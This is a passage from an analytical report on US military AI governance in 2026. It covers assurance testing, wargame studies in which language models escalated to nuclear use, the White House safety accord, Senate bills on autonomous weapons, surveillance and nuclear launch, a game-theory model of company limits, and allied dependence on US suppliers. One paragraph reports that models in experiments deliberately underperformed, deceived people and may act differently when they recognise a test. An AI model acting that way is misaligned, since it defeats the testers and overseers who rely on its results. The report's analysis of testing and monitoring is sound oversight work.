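The memorandum replaced a national security memorandum from the Biden administration, which the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) says imposed "ideological mandates". *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), from the privacy group EPIC, says the new memorandum pays only "lip service" to civil liberties. Vinh Nguyen, formerly the National Security Agency's chief responsible AI officer, is more favourable. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*, he credits it with treating speed and safeguards as joint requirements. The two views are compatible, because Nguyen mostly praises the rules for checking that a system works, while EPIC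 worries about how the government will use it.

Trump gave the Pentagon and the director of national intelligence until October 3 to submit standard methods for testing AI. He also gave the Pentagon until September 3 to update Directive 3000.09, an update Just Security described as still pending on July 24. Until the Pentagon publishes a replacement, the directive's 2023 version applies to weapons, while the January strategy and the June memorandum apply to military AI more broadly. The strategy instructed officials to align existing AI guidance with its aims but did not cancel the 2020 principles by name. The memorandum creates no rights enforceable in court, so a soldier or supplier could not use it to sue over a missing test.

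### Are current models fit for high-stakes work?

According to DefenseScoop's *Experts worry about transparency, unforeseen risks as DOD forges ahead*, Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute thought in 2025, based on published test results, that the leading commercial models would probably fall short of the usual standards for critical military systems. She warned that using them for harmless-looking office work also carries risks, because small errors can accumulate and reach decision-makers. Models have improved a great deal since then, but a better average score does not establish that a model is safe for a particular job.

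Published scores can also measure the wrong thing. An Anthropic official told DefenseScoop that Claude was the least likely model to hallucinate, or make things up, and cited the MASK leaderboard. MASK mainly tests whether a model contradicts its own beliefs under pressure. A model that reports a nonexistent bridge could still pass if the report matches its beliefs. An army would need a separate test to measure how often Claude makes such errors.

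Two studies examined how models behave in international crises. In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Payne, a strategist at King's College London, had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear powers. On each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, announced its intentions and then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. The options ranged from surrender to full-scale nuclear war, and random accidents could escalate an action beyond what the model had chosen.

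The models played 21 games totaling 329 turns. At least one side used a tactical nuclear weapon in 20 of the 21 games (95%), but all-out nuclear attacks were rare. No model gave in or withdrew, although some reduced the level of violence. The result most relevant to testing is that GPT-5.2 was fairly restrained in open-ended games but became much more aggressive when it faced a deadline. Testers who had tried only the open-ended version would have approved the model as cautious without seeing how recklessly it acted under a deadline.

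*Critical Foreign Policy Decisions (CFPD)-Benchmark* (Jensen et al., 2025) tested seven older models on 400 expert-written scenarios on subjects such as escalation and alliances. Qwen2 72B, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3.1 8B gave significantly more escalatory advice than GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. All seven models treated some countries differently from others, often recommending milder actions for China and Russia than for the United States and Britain. A military that replaces one supplier's model with another's, as the Pentagon did in 2026, may therefore unknowingly change the advice its planners receive.

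Neither study can show how often a model would recommend a nuclear strike to a real government. Payne's models played leaders, while a model used by a government would advise officials who could ignore it. Payne's models may also have treated the crisis as a game, particularly since the rules included nuclear weapons as an option. No people played the same games for comparison, so it is unclear how much of the escalation came from the models rather than the rules. With only 21 games, the differences between models are also uncertain. The studies are good evidence that a model's advice can change sharply with the circumstances, but weak evidence about what any current model would do in a war.

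Some harder evidence comes from wars, though it is about other kinds of AI. The Brennan Center describes drones sent to Ukraine by American start-ups that made errors, were hard to repair and failed against fairly basic jamming. It also cites reports that faulty AI-generated intelligence about militants informed Israeli strikes in Gaza that killed scores of civilians. Human reviewers may not catch such errors, because people can become too willing to accept a machine's recommendation.

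### What assurance would require

Assurance is the testing and evidence that show a system is reliable enough for a stated use. Assurance for the model that listens for attacks would have five steps.

The military might state in writing that the model's use is to flag messages for an analyst, who reads the original before warning anyone. If the base later wanted the model to sound the alarm itself, or to suggest where to fire back, it would need new approval. Without this rule, a tool can move from office work to targeting through a series of small changes, each made for convenience.

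The test messages should include bad reception, local slang and jokes about attacks. They should also include false plans and text meant to manipulate the model, since an enemy who knows about it may broadcast either. An enemy may plant false data for an AI to find, which Scharre compares to "cognitive land mines". The testers should also watch tired analysts use the model, because the final decision depends on both the analysts and the model.

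The base has to decide how many warnings the model may miss and how many false alarms its analysts can handle. Strict limits require a lot of testing. If a model makes no mistakes in *n* independent tests, one can be 95% confident that its true error rate is below about 3/*n*. To show that it misses fewer than 1% of warnings, the model would have to catch every one of about 300 test warnings. For a limit of one in 10,000, it would have to catch every one of about 30,000, and somebody would need to collect and check them all. The result would also hold only for messages like those in the test.

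**Monitoring.** Errors of this kind are hard to see in daily use. Suppose the base intercepts 100,000 messages a day, ten of them contain real warnings, and the model has begun to miss half. An officer who rereads 1,000 random unflagged messages each day would find a missed warning about once in 20 days. Adding 50 artificial warnings to the daily traffic and counting how many the model catches would work much better, provided that staff remove them before anybody acts on them. This test would show within a day that the model was missing about half.

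**Withdrawal.** The base should decide in advance when to stop using the model. It might return to reading messages by hand whenever the model misses more than three of the day's 50 artificial warnings. A model that misses only 1% of warnings would trigger this by chance on fewer than one day in 500. The base also needs to keep enough people who can read the messages without the model, which is easy to forget after a year of relying on it.

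A new version of the model would have to go through the tests again. The June memorandum requires suppliers to get approval before modifying a deployed model, which protects the base from a sudden change. But OpenAI would also need approval to fix a dangerous fault in a model it runs in its own cloud. A contract should therefore name an official who can give that approval at any hour.

### Who could do the testing

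Neither the developer of an AI model nor the military office buying it should make the final decision on whether it is reliable enough to use. The developer knows the model best but wants to sell it, and the office knows the military's needs but has promised its superiors quick results. Congress gave the Pentagon an independent office for operational testing in the 1980s for much the same reason. In 2025, the Pentagon cut the testing office's size in half.

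DefenseScoop asked the Pentagon's AI office whether and how it had vetted the four companies' models before the July 2025 awards. An official replied that the office would assess "both the opportunities and risks" during the prototype work and was using "risk management practices", but declined to say more. Jack Shanahan, who ran the Pentagon's joint AI centre after Project Maven, thought the office should simply have said that it would work closely with the companies to test the models.

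The answer does not prove that nobody tested anything. Buying a prototype to test it is reasonable, and Khlaaf agrees that some experimental contracts may not need a full evaluation first. But she pointed out that these contracts mentioned "critical national security challenges", and that even an experiment can expose secret data. The Pentagon's later statement in court that it tests each version of Claude is somewhat reassuring, but it has not published the thresholds or results, so outsiders can't judge whether the tests were demanding.

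Shanahan also wanted to know whether the companies had handed over their models' weights (the trained parameters). Government testers who had the weights could examine a model's inner workings, retrain copies to bring out hidden behaviour and confirm that nobody had changed the version they approved. Anthropic told DefenseScoop that it does not share its weights. As a compromise, cleared testers might work with the weights in a secure room that the developer controls.

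Testing can still fail if a model behaves differently when it recognises a test. Scharre notes that in experiments, models have deliberately underperformed and tried to deceive people, which he calls "a new kind of insider threat". This gives the military another reason to keep checking a model after approving it.

A civilian body could help with testing, since it would not have to defend the sale or the purchase. Nguyen recalls that the Biden administration sent frontier models to the National Institute of Standards and Technology for voluntary testing. The June memorandum instead moves this work into the national security agencies, which can use secret data and realistic missions but are also the customers. A separate White House framework for reviewing frontier models is voluntary and was still unpublished in September, when ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*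 (2026) asked Trump to release it.

The most promising arrangement is for the developer to disclose known flaws, the military unit to write the tests, and an independent office with cleared staff to run them and sign the result. The Pentagon already has an office that could take on that last role, but it would need to hire people again.

### The White House accord

On September 29, 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #83*). "Super intelligence" is the administration's name for AI in general. The commitments are voluntary and cover internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House was considering whether to make them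 legally binding.

The administration's AI task force set the accord's first deadlines on December 3, when it met with the companies. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters story, lists SpaceX, xAI's parent company, among the participants. By December 31, each company is to hire an outside auditor and set up an internal team to monitor the safety of its models. Standards for internal controls and board reviews are due in January, according to Stan (2026) in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quotes a description of the accord as "nonbinding", and Faisal (2026), in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31*, notes that companies face no penalty for missing a deadline.

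Under these deadlines, the auditors will arrive before the companies have agreed on the minimum standards, so at first the auditors may have to decide for themselves what to check. A good auditor could still find weaknesses that a company had missed or preferred not to mention, which would help every customer, including the Pentagon.

The accord applies to military use only indirectly. An audit of the ordinary version of Claude or Gemini would reveal something about the military version, because the two share most of their training. It would not cover the changes a developer makes for defence users, the data an integrator feeds into the model, or the way officers use the answers. To examine those, an auditor would need security clearances and the Pentagon's consent, and the reported commitments provide for neither. Palantir, whose software brings several of these models to the battlefield,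 has not signed the accord.

The government could close part of this gap by accepting the civilian audits as evidence and adding its own tests for each mission. That would avoid duplicate work and give the companies a commercial reason to take the audits seriously. The audits should not replace the mission tests, because a system that passes a civilian audit may still fail on a military mission.

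### A reliable system for a use the developer rejects

Anthropic signed the accord four days after an appeals court upheld its exclusion from military systems. It could agree with the government on audits while still opposing it in court because their dispute was only partly about reliability. Good test results could weaken Anthropic's case against autonomous weapons, but not its objection to mass surveillance. For example, a model that matches phones to their owners would become more dangerous to the people it identifies if its accuracy rose from 10% to 99%.

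Nguyen draws a similar distinction in his article for the Council on Foreign Relations. The June memorandum settles who controls a system in the field and rules out unlawful surveillance, but it does not settle who may decide which uses are acceptable. Nguyen thinks Congress should decide. The memorandum also directs agencies to end contracts, as far as the law allows, with companies that repeatedly violate its policies, though it permits waivers of up to a year. A company that insists on its own limits therefore risks losing its contracts even if its model performs well.

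The disagreement can even affect the tests. The memorandum defines reliability as performing "as required", and steerability as pursuing "a given set of objectives", but the developer and the military may have different requirements and objectives. If an officer asks for profiles of everyone who attended a protest and the model declines, the Pentagon's tester might record a failure and the developer's tester a success. Engineers can't settle which tester is right by measuring how often the model declines, so the two sides have to agree on the permitted uses before they can finish writing the test.

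## Agreeing which military uses to rule out

Most proposals for limits on military AI name the same three uses: fully autonomous weapons, domestic mass surveillance and AI control of nuclear launch. Few people defend any of them. Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell said in February 2026 that the department had "no interest" in mass surveillance of Americans or in weapons that work "without human involvement", according to Newswav's *One of the lawmakers in illegal orders video introduces bill*. In June the Senate Armed Services Committee included some form of ban on each of the three uses in its draft of the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the annual law that sets American defence policy. There is much less agreement on how to define these uses.

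### Fully autonomous weapons

Suppose a drone patrols a road and picks out trucks to attack, while a soldier watches on a screen and can stop it at any moment. UN guidance, quoted in JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026), defines autonomous weapons as those that identify, select and engage targets without human intervention. That leaves the drone's status unclear, since the soldier could intervene but need not. The HALO Act, a bill by Senator Adam Schiff (U.S. Senate, *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026*, 2026), clearly covers the drone because it includes weapons that a supervisor can override.

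In a position paper for UN talks in 2018, China described the weapons that concerned it as lethal, free of human control from start to finish, impossible to stop, indiscriminate, and able to learn in ways people did not expect. A weapon with an off switch falls outside this definition, so China can support a ban on the weapons it described without giving up any it is likely to build.

American companies and officials argue less about how to define autonomous weapons than about how much human involvement to require. Anthropic ruled out fully autonomous weapons until models are more reliable, whereas OpenAI's ban applies only where law or Pentagon policy already requires human control. Google's contract reportedly calls for "appropriate human oversight". The Senate committee's draft would forbid lethal force without "appropriate levels of human judgment", a phrase from the Pentagon's own directive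 on autonomous weapons. Liang (2026) points out in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* that the phrase has never had a clear definition.

The committee based its draft largely on a bill by two Democratic senators, Chris Coons and Jack Reed, which does try to define the phrase. That bill, the U.S. Senate's *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026* (2026), sets out two "levels of human judgment". A weapon belongs in Level 1 if its failure would pose little or no risk to human life, and in Level 2 if the risk is moderate or high. But these levels describe how dangerous a weapon's failure would be, and the definition does not specify what a person has to do before a Level 2 weapon fires.

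The Coons–Reed bill's review and oversight rules also have an exemption for some weapons that nobody continuously monitors. The defence secretary would have to find such a weapon safer and more reliable than the supervised alternatives and notify the defence committees in Congress. The exemption would apply if no committee objected within 30 days. This is sensible if the weapons are tested honestly. An automatic interceptor that hits fewer friendly aircraft than a tired crew would is a better weapon, and Anthropic's own objection rests on reliability. But the secretary who wants the weapon would also decide whether it is safer and more reliable.

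A strict rule makes a military less effective. Under the HALO Act, an uncrewed weapon that loses contact with its operator could still attack a target the operator had already chosen, but could not choose a new one. Armies want autonomy partly for when contact is lost. In a podcast for the Carnegie Council, Paul Scharre describes autonomy in Ukraine as a response to jamming. His essay for CNAS adds that large drone swarms will be too much for people to follow, so defenders will hand more decisions to machines. Human supervision of those decisions may then be only a formality.

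A distinction between machines and people as targets might be easier to agree on than a measure of human judgment. The Coons–Reed bill already exempts supervised systems that defend against sudden attacks by engaging "materiel targets", such as incoming missiles. Stop Killer Robots, a coalition that campaigns for a treaty, particularly emphasizes banning autonomous weapons aimed at people. A rule that no weapon may select a person as its target by itself would still leave hard cases, such as whether a weapon may target a truck with a driver inside. But a tester could check whether a weapon complies with that rule, which isn't possible with a requirement for "appropriate" human judgment.

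### Domestic mass surveillance

Parnell called mass surveillance of Americans illegal. But the Pentagon considers it lawful to buy Americans' location records from data brokers, so it may not consider it illegal for an army command to profile the owners of 200,000 phones. BGR's *This New AI Bill Would Do More Than Just Ban Surveilling Americans* reports that the Pentagon told Anthropic the department's guidelines already forbade mass surveillance. Anthropic thought the guidelines had loopholes.

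The Coons–Reed bill comes close to closing this gap. It forbids the defence secretary to use AI without a warrant for "monitoring, tracking, profiling, or targeting" people believed to be in the United States. It also restricts the analysis of information about them "regardless of the origin of the data used", which seems to be aimed at purchases from brokers. But the same sentence exempts "activities conducted in accordance with applicable provisions of law". The Pentagon's lawyers could argue that buying the records is lawful, so the profiles are exempt. A court might reject this argument because it would leave little of the ban. Congress could avoid the problem by naming the laws it means, such as the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act.

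Liang finds the committee's text less specific on domestic surveillance than the other Democratic proposals. Senator Elissa Slotkin's bill, introduced in March, would for instance prohibit AI-aided monitoring without an individualised legal basis, according to congress.wiki's *AI Guardrails Act of 2026*. That test is much harder to meet with a bulk purchase, since nobody has a separate reason to suspect each of 200,000 people.

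The proposals also protect different people. The Coons–Reed wording depends on where a person is, so it covers a French tourist in Chicago but not an American who lives in Paris. Anthropic's restriction covered Americans. Rosen notes in *The Pentagon-Anthropic dispute reflects governance failures* that neither Anthropic's terms nor OpenAI's prohibits mass surveillance of foreigners, a practice that has worried American allies since Edward Snowden's disclosures in 2013.

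### AI control of nuclear launch

A ban on letting AI launch nuclear weapons is the easiest to agree on. No government admits to wanting a system that could do this, and no frontier AI company would lose a contract by refusing to build one. In its 2022 nuclear policy review, the United States promised to keep a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to "informing and executing" a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. Britain and France made a similar commitment that year. In November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed in Lima that people should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Russia joined neither the British and French commitment nor the Biden-Xi statement.

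The restrictions differ in which steps before a nuclear launch decision they cover. The Senate committee's draft bans AI from any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon". Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's bill would also ban AI from nuclear targeting, which the committee left out. The American promise of 2022 is broader still, because it also covers "informing" a decision, which includes warning that an attack is under way.

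That warning is probably the greater danger. A model might combine satellite and radar data and report, with 97% confidence, that 200 missiles are approaching, and a president with only a few minutes to decide might order a launch. Nobody would have broken the ban, because a person made the decision, even though the model's report might have determined it. A more useful rule would require officers to confirm any such report against the original sensor data before it reaches the president. Checking would take time that a president may not have, which helps explain why governments prefer to talk about the launch itself.

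### Why one company's limit is fragile

Anthropic tried to rule out autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance through its own terms. A simple game theory model shows why a single company will struggle to do this.

Two firms compete for a military contract worth 10. The buyer wants unrestricted terms, and a firm that accepts them loses staff and reputation worth 4. If both firms refuse, the buyer drops the demand and they share the contract, so each gets 5. If only one accepts, it wins the whole contract and gets 10 − 4 = 6, while the other gets 0. If both accept, they share the contract and each loses 4, so each gets 5 − 4 = 1.

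| | Firm B holds out | Firm B yields |
|---|---|---|
| Firm A holds out | A gets 5, B gets 5 | A gets 0, B gets 6 |
| Firm A yields | A gets 6, B gets 0 | A gets 1, B gets 1 |

If B holds out, A gets 6 by yielding and 5 by holding out. If B yields, A gets 1 by yielding and 0 by holding out. So whatever B does, A does better by yielding, and B can reason the same way. If both yield, each gets 1, although each would have got 5 if both had held out. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

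The result depends on the cost of yielding, *c*. A firm that yields alone gets 10 − *c* instead of 5, and a firm that yields along with its rival gets 5 − *c* instead of 0. In both cases, yielding is better if *c* is below 5, and holding out is better if *c* is above 5. If enough engineers threaten to leave and the cost rises from 4 to 6, each firm does better by holding out, even if its rival gives in. A staff protest can therefore change a company's decision without making the contract worthless.

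A legal ban, a binding pledge and government retaliation change the payoffs in other ways.

| Situation | If the rival holds out | If the rival yields | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | Hold out 5, yield 6 | Hold out 0, yield 1 | Yield |
| Law bans the use | 5 either way | 5 either way | No difference |
| Joint pledge, with a penalty of 2 for breaking it | Hold out 5, yield 4 | Hold out 0, yield −1 | Hold out |
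| Government punishes each refusal with a loss of 3 | Hold out 2, yield 6 | Hold out −3, yield 1 | Yield |

Under a legal ban, the buyer cannot use anyone's model for the forbidden purpose. The firms can then accept an "any lawful use" clause without giving up anything they wanted to protect, so they share the contract without incurring the 4. This assumes the law is clear. If the military's lawyers can interpret it loosely, the original problem returns.

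A pledge works in the model if the penalty is larger than 1, because a firm gains only 1 by yielding. But the pledge has to cover every firm whose AI model the buyer would accept. Otherwise a third firm could take the whole contract and leave both signatories with nothing.

Government retaliation raises a firm's gain from yielding from 1 to 4, so a pledge would hold only if the penalty for breaking it were above 4. If the government's retaliation were larger than 4, two firms that held out together would each get less than 1. They would be better off yielding together and would have no reason to want a pledge.

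Firms also meet again in later competitions, which could help them hold out. Suppose each holds out until the other yields, and always yields after that. Yielding first gains a firm 1 today and loses it 4 in every later round. If the firm values next round's money at a fraction *d* of today's, it does at least as well by holding out when 4*d*/(1 − *d*) is at least 1, which means *d* is at least 0.2. Most companies are far more patient than that. But each would have to know when the other had yielded, and the terms of classified contracts are secret.

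### What the companies did in 2026

The events of 2026 largely fit the model. xAI accepted "all lawful use" while Anthropic was still negotiating, and OpenAI signed on the day of the designation. Google followed in April, with limits reportedly worded only as things the military "should not" do.

OpenAI had said that it shared Anthropic's concerns about surveillance and autonomous weapons. It also said publicly that the Pentagon should not designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk. When Sam Altman announced OpenAI's agreement, he said the company was asking the Pentagon to offer the same terms to all AI companies. But these were looser terms, and OpenAI had already accepted them. If OpenAI had refused to sign until the Pentagon accepted firm limits for everyone, the two companies would have been holding out together, as the staff letter "We Will Not Be Divided" had urged.

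Anthropic's refusal, which seems to contradict the model, makes sense if the company stood to lose much more than 4 by yielding. Its leaders had staked its reputation on safety, and the contract was a tiny part of its revenue. The refusal then made signing more attractive to OpenAI, since a firm gets 6 if it yields alone but only 1 if its rival also yields.

The model's fit with the events is weaker evidence than it looks, because a company that never cared much about the limits would also have signed. The events therefore can't show how many signatories gave up something they wanted. The model also assumes that the buyer concedes when both firms hold out, but Hegseth might instead have used the Defense Production Act against both or waited for a third company.

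### Competition law and joint pledges

American AI companies would risk breaking antitrust law if they tried to solve this problem by agreeing with one another on what they will sell. The Sherman Act of 1890 forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, which can include an agreement among competitors to refuse a customer's terms.

Two Supreme Court cases show the risk. In *FTC v. Superior Court Trial Lawyers Association* (1990), lawyers who defended poor people in Washington jointly stopped taking cases until the city raised their fees. The court held that this was illegal even if the cause was good. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers had agreed not to bid against one another on price. They argued that price competition would lead to unsafe buildings, but the court rejected public safety as a defence.

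AI companies could reply that they would not be fixing a price or earning more from the restriction. A court might then weigh the pledge's benefits against its harm to competition instead of condemning it automatically. But few company lawyers would advise risking an antitrust case, since the Justice Department, which could bring one, belongs to the same administration as the Pentagon.

Companies have safer ways to reach the same result. Each can adopt a limit independently, although this returns them to the original dilemma. They can also lobby Congress together for a ban, since American courts generally protect joint petitions to the government, even by competitors. The government can also organise the agreement. The Defense Production Act, which Hegseth threatened to use against Anthropic, lets the president approve voluntary agreements among companies and gives those that follow them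 a defence against competition claims. An administration that wants unrestricted terms has no reason to organise such an agreement, but a later one might.

### Attempts to put the limits into American law

Slotkin's AI Guardrails Act of March 17, 2026, was an early attempt to put all three bans into one law. Office of Senator Elissa Slotkin's *Slotkin Legislation Puts Common-sense Guardrails on DOD AI Use* (2026) describes the bill's aim as setting "left and right limits". Her *AI Guardrails Act 1 Pager* (2026) argues that some command decisions are too risky for machines, however good the machines become. The bill would still let the defence secretary waive the ban on autonomous lethal force, but only personally and in writing. Congress.wiki shows no progress on the bill itself since she introduced it.

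Gillibrand introduced S. 4656 on June 2. On June 8, Schiff introduced a bill, and Coons and Reed introduced another. The Office of Senator Chris Coons (2026) linked the Coons–Reed bill directly to the Pentagon's attempts to "blacklist" companies that insisted on safeguards. According to Axios' *Dems introduce bill for "responsible" defense AI* (2026), a memo about the bill described a manual override that the Pentagon would have to keep "until AI systems achieve a reliability threshold".

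All of these senators are Democrats, and separate bills from the minority party seldom pass. Their proposals are more likely to become law as part of the NDAA, because Congress passes one every year. Slotkin told NOTUS, for *Lawmakers Move to Draw Red Lines Around the Pentagon’s Use of AI*, that she expected her limits to go into the committee's base text, the version it starts from. "Base text means there's [bipartisan] agreement," she said. Liang reports that the Republican majority accepted language close to the Coons–Reed bill. The committee also added a requirement that commanders keep "ultimate human responsibility" over the use of force. *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’* (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026) attributes this requirement to Senator Mark Kelly.

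Despite the bans in its draft, the committee urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of autonomy and AI, and would create a command for robotics and autonomous systems. As safeguards, the draft would require weapons to let operators intervene or take manual control, and would require the military to keep records of the data and logic behind each choice of target. A central repository would hold reports of failures and near misses. The Pentagon's independent testing office would check that systems work as expected, although the administration has proposed cutting that office's budget by two-thirds.

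Testing rules written for ships and missiles may fit AI models badly. Under the Coons–Reed bill, an approval would last three years and extend to any "substantially similar variant". If officials treated each new version of Claude or ChatGPT as a variant, a single approval could cover several generations of models with different faults. But the bill requires further testing after changes to a system, so whether this happened would depend largely on how the testing office defined a change.

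The House passed its own NDAA on July 22. That version would require the Pentagon to update its policies on autonomous weapons and AI, but mostly let it decide their content. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Senate NDAA Draft Strengthens Human Oversight of Autonomous Weapons* criticises the House draft for adding no stronger requirements for human control. On December 8, the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released a text negotiated from the two versions. The wording examined here comes from the June proposals, which negotiators were free to change. No version binds the Pentagon until it becomes law.

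### Declarations and UN talks

The United States launched the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in February 2023. More than 50 states have endorsed it, but not China or Russia. The endorsing states' commitments include reviewing new systems for compliance with international law, testing them, and being able to switch them off if they behave in unintended ways. The declaration is not legally binding and bans no weapon. Its first version called for human control over decisions to use nuclear weapons, but the version states endorsed that November omitted this.

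A series of summits called REAIM, for "responsible AI in the military domain", has followed a similar path, losing its most important signatories as its texts became more detailed. At the first, in The Hague in 2023, both the United States and China supported a general call to action. In Seoul in 2024, about 60 states endorsed a "Blueprint for Action" that restored the language on nuclear weapons, but China declined. At the third summit, in the Spanish city of A Coruña in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries present signed the declaration, and the United States and China were not among them.

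Talks on binding rules take place under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which has 128 member states and decides by consensus. *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (Løvold, 2026) reports that 163 countries voted for a UN resolution on autonomous weapons on October 29, 2026. Seven states, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, wanted 25 days of negotiations and a draft protocol within a year. Peru's ambassador, Elmer Schialer, proposed a slower timetable, with 15 days of talks a year in 2027 and 2028.

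On November 21, the member states agreed to a weaker plan, in which a group of government experts will spend 2027 and 2028 developing an international text. The states put off deciding whether it will be binding. The United States preferred voluntary norms, JURIST reports, and Russia argued that existing law already covers the technology. Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one, but the states decide by consensus, so these two objections were enough to prevent it.

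JURIST quotes the conference's Swiss president calling the result a "significant step forward", while the International Committee of the Red Cross regretted the lack of a clear mandate for a treaty. Both reactions are reasonable, because after more than ten years of discussion the experts now have to produce a text, but any state can still block it. The 98 governments could negotiate a treaty elsewhere, as others did with the 1997 ban on anti-personnel mines. The United States, Russia and China never joined that ban, and would probably stay out of a new treaty too.

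### Which instruments could hold

Companies and militaries can rely on a limit only if it is specific, binds rivals, allows others to detect breaches, and survives a change of government.

| Instrument | Specific? | Binds rivals? | Can others detect breaches? | Survives a change of government? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One company's restriction | Often | No | Rarely on classified networks | Only if the new government accepts it |
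| Joint company pledge | Could be | Signatories only | Rarely on classified networks | Yes, unless the government punishes it |
| Pentagon directive on autonomous weapons | On reviews, but not on human judgment | All American weapons suppliers | Mainly by the Pentagon itself | No; Trump has ordered a rewrite |
| Senate committee's draft, if enacted | On nuclear launch; less so on the rest | All suppliers to the Pentagon | Partly, through records and reports | Yes, unless Congress repeals it |
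| US–Chinese nuclear statement | Yes, but narrow | Politically, the two countries | No | Not reliably |
| Political Declaration and REAIM texts | No | No | No | No |
| UN text due by 2028 | Undecided | Only states that join, if it is binding | Undecided | Probably, if it is binding |

A statute is the best option for relations between companies and the military, because no company could gain an advantage by being the first to give in to the military's demands. It would also apply when the Pentagon runs an open-weight model or builds its own, which no company's terms can cover. But even a good statute would need someone outside the chain of command to examine the records. The Coons–Reed bill would require privacy assessments for AI that uses certain protected personal data, but the Pentagon's own privacy office would conduct them.

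None of the American instruments binds a foreign army, and how much this matters depends on the use. The United States loses nothing to China by requiring a warrant before its army profiles people in the United States. It also gains little from letting a machine decide to launch a nuclear weapon, whatever China does. Autonomous weapons are different, because a country that keeps a person in every decision could lose a battle to one that does not. Armies then face much the same dilemma as the two firms, but no legislature can change the incentives for all of them. Congress could therefore ban warrantless profiling and machine-decided nuclear launches now, while tying its limits on autonomous weapons to test results and reviewing those limits when the UN experts finish in 2028.

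## How the relationship works outside the United States

An act of Congress would bind the Pentagon, but most other armed forces that want frontier AI buy it from a country whose laws they can't change. Most European governments depend on foreign companies, which answer first to the US government. China can direct its own companies. Ukraine is at war and needs help urgently, but it also has combat data that AI firms can't get elsewhere.

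### What dependence costs a European army

On June 12, 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals' access to its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone (Anthropic, *Redeploying Fable 5*, 2026). The government lifted the order on June 30, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. Mythos 5, a version for trusted security partners with fewer safeguards, came back first for a group of American organisations.

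Anthropic disagreed with the order. The government was worried about a way around Fable 5's safeguards, but Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) argues that other public models could find the same software flaws. Anthropic's objection did not help foreign customers. They could still use its older models, but an army that had built a service on Fable 5 would have lost that service overnight. A copy on the army's own servers would have been safer, since the Pentagon kept using its installed Claude models for months after its break with Anthropic.

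Washington can also decide which allies get access to a model. At first, only a few countries, including Britain, could evaluate Anthropic's Mythos, according to *US control of frontier AI looms over NATO summit* (Stanciuc, 2026). *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that the government also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners.

NATO members agreed on principles for responsible military AI, and Europeans assumed that the weapons they bought from the United States would comply. *Europeanising NATO* (2026), a brief from the Estonian think tank International Centre for Defence and Security, finds that American policy has since moved away from that consensus and now puts speed first. A European army that buys American targeting software may therefore have to test for itself whether the product meets NATO's principles.

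### HCSS's advice to smaller states

De Spiegeleire and colleagues wrote their 2017 report for small and medium-sized countries, with funding from the Dutch defence ministry. They expected the United States and China to spend so much on AI for combat that a smaller country would get poor value from competing. They recommended that it watch the leaders and "acquire opportunistically", letting others pay for the research.

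They thought a smaller country would get more for its own money by spending it on non-combat uses of AI. AI could take over much of the paperwork in defence ministries, help government departments coordinate, and support efforts to prevent conflicts. They recommended starting with a list of applications that would fit existing structures, and they wanted ministries to protect new ideas from expensive older programmes, which already have powerful supporters.

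The advice about money has proved sound. The Netherlands could hardly have financed a frontier model from its defence budget, and office work has become a common military use of such models. But opportunistic buying works only while the leader will sell on acceptable terms. The Dutch military now uses some Palantir software and wants a European replacement within two years, according to *European defense firms challenge Palantir as militaries seek US alternatives*, a Reuters story in The Jerusalem Post.

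### How NATO, Britain, France and Germany have responded

NATO bought Palantir's Maven Smart System in 2025. The purchase took about six months, making it one of the fastest in the alliance's history. Pierre Vandier, a senior NATO commander, said Palantir had "no real competitor" able to deliver as quickly. The European Conservative's *Europe Has No Rival to Palantir’s War AI, NATO Says* reports that he challenged European companies to prove they could deliver working systems fast. In June 2026, NATO declared Maven ready for regular use throughout its command structure.

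Palantir says nobody can switch NATO's system off remotely from the United States, according to InternetUA's *Європа шукає альтернативи американському військовому софту Palantir* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of a Reuters story. Even if that is right, NATO would still need updates and engineers, and an American export order could stop both while the installed software kept running. *How NATO can integrate AI to prevail in future algorithmic warfare* (Kunertova, 2026) recommends that the alliance rehearse with backup systems and proposes a code of conduct for dealing with AI companies. The code would cover the risk of an exclusive group of suppliers and the rules for civilian software engineers in war zones.

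Britain has stayed closest to the American companies. In September 2025 Palantir promised to invest up to £1.5 billion in the country. That December the defence ministry gave it a three-year, £240 million contract without a competition. British law requires departments to publish such contracts within 90 days or state publicly why they are withholding them. *MoD failed to publish £240m Palantir contract* (Amin, 2026) reports that the ministry did neither and later blamed an administrative error.

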